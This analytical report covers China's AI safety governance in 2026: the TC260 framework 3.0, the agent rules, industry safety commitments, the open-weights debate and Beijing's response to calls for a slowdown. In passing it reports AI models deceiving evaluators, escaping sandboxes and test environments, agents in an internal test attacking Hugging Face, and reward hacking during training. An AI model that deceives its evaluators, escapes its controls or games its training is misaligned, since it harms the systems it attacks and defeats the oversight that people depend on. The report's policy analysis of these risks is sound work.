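China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued version 3.0 of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. Zhao says that in the new version the government mentions models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators and break out of test environments, and asks developers to validate safety during training.

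The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has already shown signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of development will escape human control. In 2024 the committee had treated loss of control as something that might happen one day. A few lines later, however, the 2026 preface calls innovation the first priority.

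Amodei had published his first call for a slowdown two days before the release. This document runs to about 130 pages with its English translation, and a committee could hardly have produced it in that time, so it was not a reply to him.

None of the three versions is binding. Zhao points out that version 3.0 gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to ongoing access while a company trains a model, the kind of access METR has at Anthropic by agreement. Chinese officials can inspect training data and algorithms, but they do so because the company offers a public service, often when it is about to launch the service.

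China requires developers to block at least 10,000 keywords but lets them decide how to guard against losing control of a model. The best argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows which tests for deception or escape work, and a bad test written into law might do more harm than none. Schuett and colleagues gave Western governments similar advice but also recommended monitoring developers closely, which China does not do during training.

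The guidance may become more formal over time. The chatbot tests also began as a technical document and became a national standard about 20 months later. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the CAC also uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

### Rules for agents

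Chinese officials have moved further on AI agents. Four documents were in force or under way by the autumn of 2026.

| Document | Date | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry | May 2026 | Controlling agents' behaviour and informing users | Official policy; press accounts mention no penalties |
| TC260 practice guide | July 2026 | Deploying and using agents securely | Guidance |
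| Second TC260 practice guide | Draft of 18 September 2026 | Developing agent systems securely | Guidance, still a draft |
| National standard | In drafting by September 2026 | Agent safety | Mandatory once it takes effect |

The May policy, the most substantive so far, lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and directs developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. They must also guard against poisoned training data and other tampering. Users should know what an agent has decided on its own and still make the final decision.

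Better discovery and blocking would have helped at OpenAI in July. It is less certain that the policy would cover a similar case in China, because a company could read it as applying only to products, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get round sandboxes and attack real systems. This warning closely matches what American companies had disclosed over the summer, so Chinese regulators were evidently learning from accidents abroad. No Chinese developer seems to have published a comparable account of its own tests, which leaves regulators less to learn from at home.

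Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Its value will depend on who has to follow it. It will miss agents in internal testing if it covers only companies that offer agents to the public. If it makes the original developer responsible for every agent, Moonshot would be responsible for copies of K3 that it cannot monitor. The standard should probably require the developer to test the model before release and whoever runs the agent to control what it can access.

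### What Chinese developers say about their own safety work

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before making them public and to keep testing them afterwards, including by attacking their own safeguards and checking alignment. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

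According to Zhang and colleagues, the published pledges set no capability thresholds and do not say what a company will do if a model fails. An outsider would therefore find it hard to show that a company had broken them, whereas OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a specific promise.

Also in July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a fuller framework with two kinds of threshold. When a model nears a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a "red line", for example by making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, can lead to limits on further development or release. The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control, and names the benchmarks to use. It closely resembles the American frameworks, but the two organisations meant it as an example for other developers,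 and none of the four companies behind China's strongest open models wrote it.

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. If the report is right, the company was looking for some of the most important dangers. Outsiders can't judge how thoroughly it tested or what it would have done about a bad result. Moonshot's launch material and Alibaba's signature on the 2024 commitments leave the same questions open about those companies.

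The best published evidence about several of these companies comes from outside them. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, and one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code out of a model. Since a Chinese institute can already run such tests, the CAC could ask for them at filing without having to invent them.

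Zhao notes that Zhipu and MiniMax have listed their shares and that Moonshot has reportedly moved towards a listing in Hong Kong. Investors who want growth give a company a reason to release models sooner, though a shortage of computing power may force it to delay training. A listing could also bring more disclosure, as Anthropic's did.

### The argument over open weights

Supporters of open weights got their best example when Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in. Chinese developers promote open models partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect, adapt and run them for defence.

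Being able to inspect weights also helps safety research. Agarwal could test the official K3 weights without Moonshot's filter or permission, whereas METR needed Anthropic's agreement to study its unreleased models. But researchers can learn little from weights about how a company trained a model or what went wrong during training. Anthropic found the reward hacking by Mythos in training records, and Moonshot has not released its training records.

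However, a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If a tester discovers next year that K3 has a dangerous capability, Moonshot can fix its own service and publish a better version, but the old copies will still work. Anyone with enough skill can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that tests for misuse matter especially for open-weight models, because they largely lack the safeguards a company would normally apply during use. It also calls these tests immature and often opaque.

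K3's size offers some protection for now. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more AI chips. Someone with only a laptop can't do that, but a criminal group that can rent computers could, and a foreign intelligence service could do so more easily.

Open models also limit what American companies can achieve by restricting access to their own, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If open models follow about six months behind, defenders have about six months to fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Zvi expected in July that an open model would match Mythos in a few months. Restricting a closed model only delays the danger, but the delay is still worthwhile because organisations can repair a lot of software in half a year.

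The release of K3 looks defensible in hindsight. K3 scored well below models already in use on hacking tests, and nobody seems to have tied a major attack to it by early December. The lack of test results for biological weapons risk is a larger gap. Zvi found no standard results for any of the leading open models, and users reported that K3 had no safeguards against requests related to these weapons. A developer should have those results before it releases a model's weights, because it cannot undo the release, and China has no rule that clearly requires them.

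### Beijing and the calls to slow down

Chinese state media were hostile when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development in September. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a fuller version of the Reuters article, quotes a China Daily editorial that called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

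They had some reason for suspicion. As Zhao points out, Amodei's essay combined a slower pace with measures to keep the United States ahead, including a block on chip sales to China and limits on distillation. A Chinese official could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still conclude that the plan would keep China behind. But this objection is about which country the slowdown would disadvantage, and it does not rebut the argument that development is too fast.

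The foreign ministry was more measured. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". A day later, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" and said the United Nations should play the main role in governing it. He took no position on any particular way of slowing development.

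Since early 2026 the Chinese government has pushed to bring AI into every industry. It can hold products back, as it did with chatbots in 2023, but that delayed their launch and did not stop companies from training them. Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was chiefly concerned that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

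In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Only two months earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese policymakers generally saw AI as a manageable technology. The essay does not set policy, but officials who want binding rules on frontier models can now quote a party journal in support.

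On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, the standards could cover the stages that the filing system leaves out. But they could still fail to cover a release of weights if they again apply only to companies that serve the public.

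In September the two governments also agreed to open a regular dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed that each side notify the other of certain AI incidents that affect national security. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, wants companies and researchers to have direct channels as well. That seems wise after the July accidents, when even Anthropic and the British government's testers do not appear to have warned each other in time.

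Open weights would make notification harder. If a copy of K3 run by someone else broke into a company's systems, Moonshot would have no transcripts like those OpenAI had in July, and it might learn of the attack from the news.
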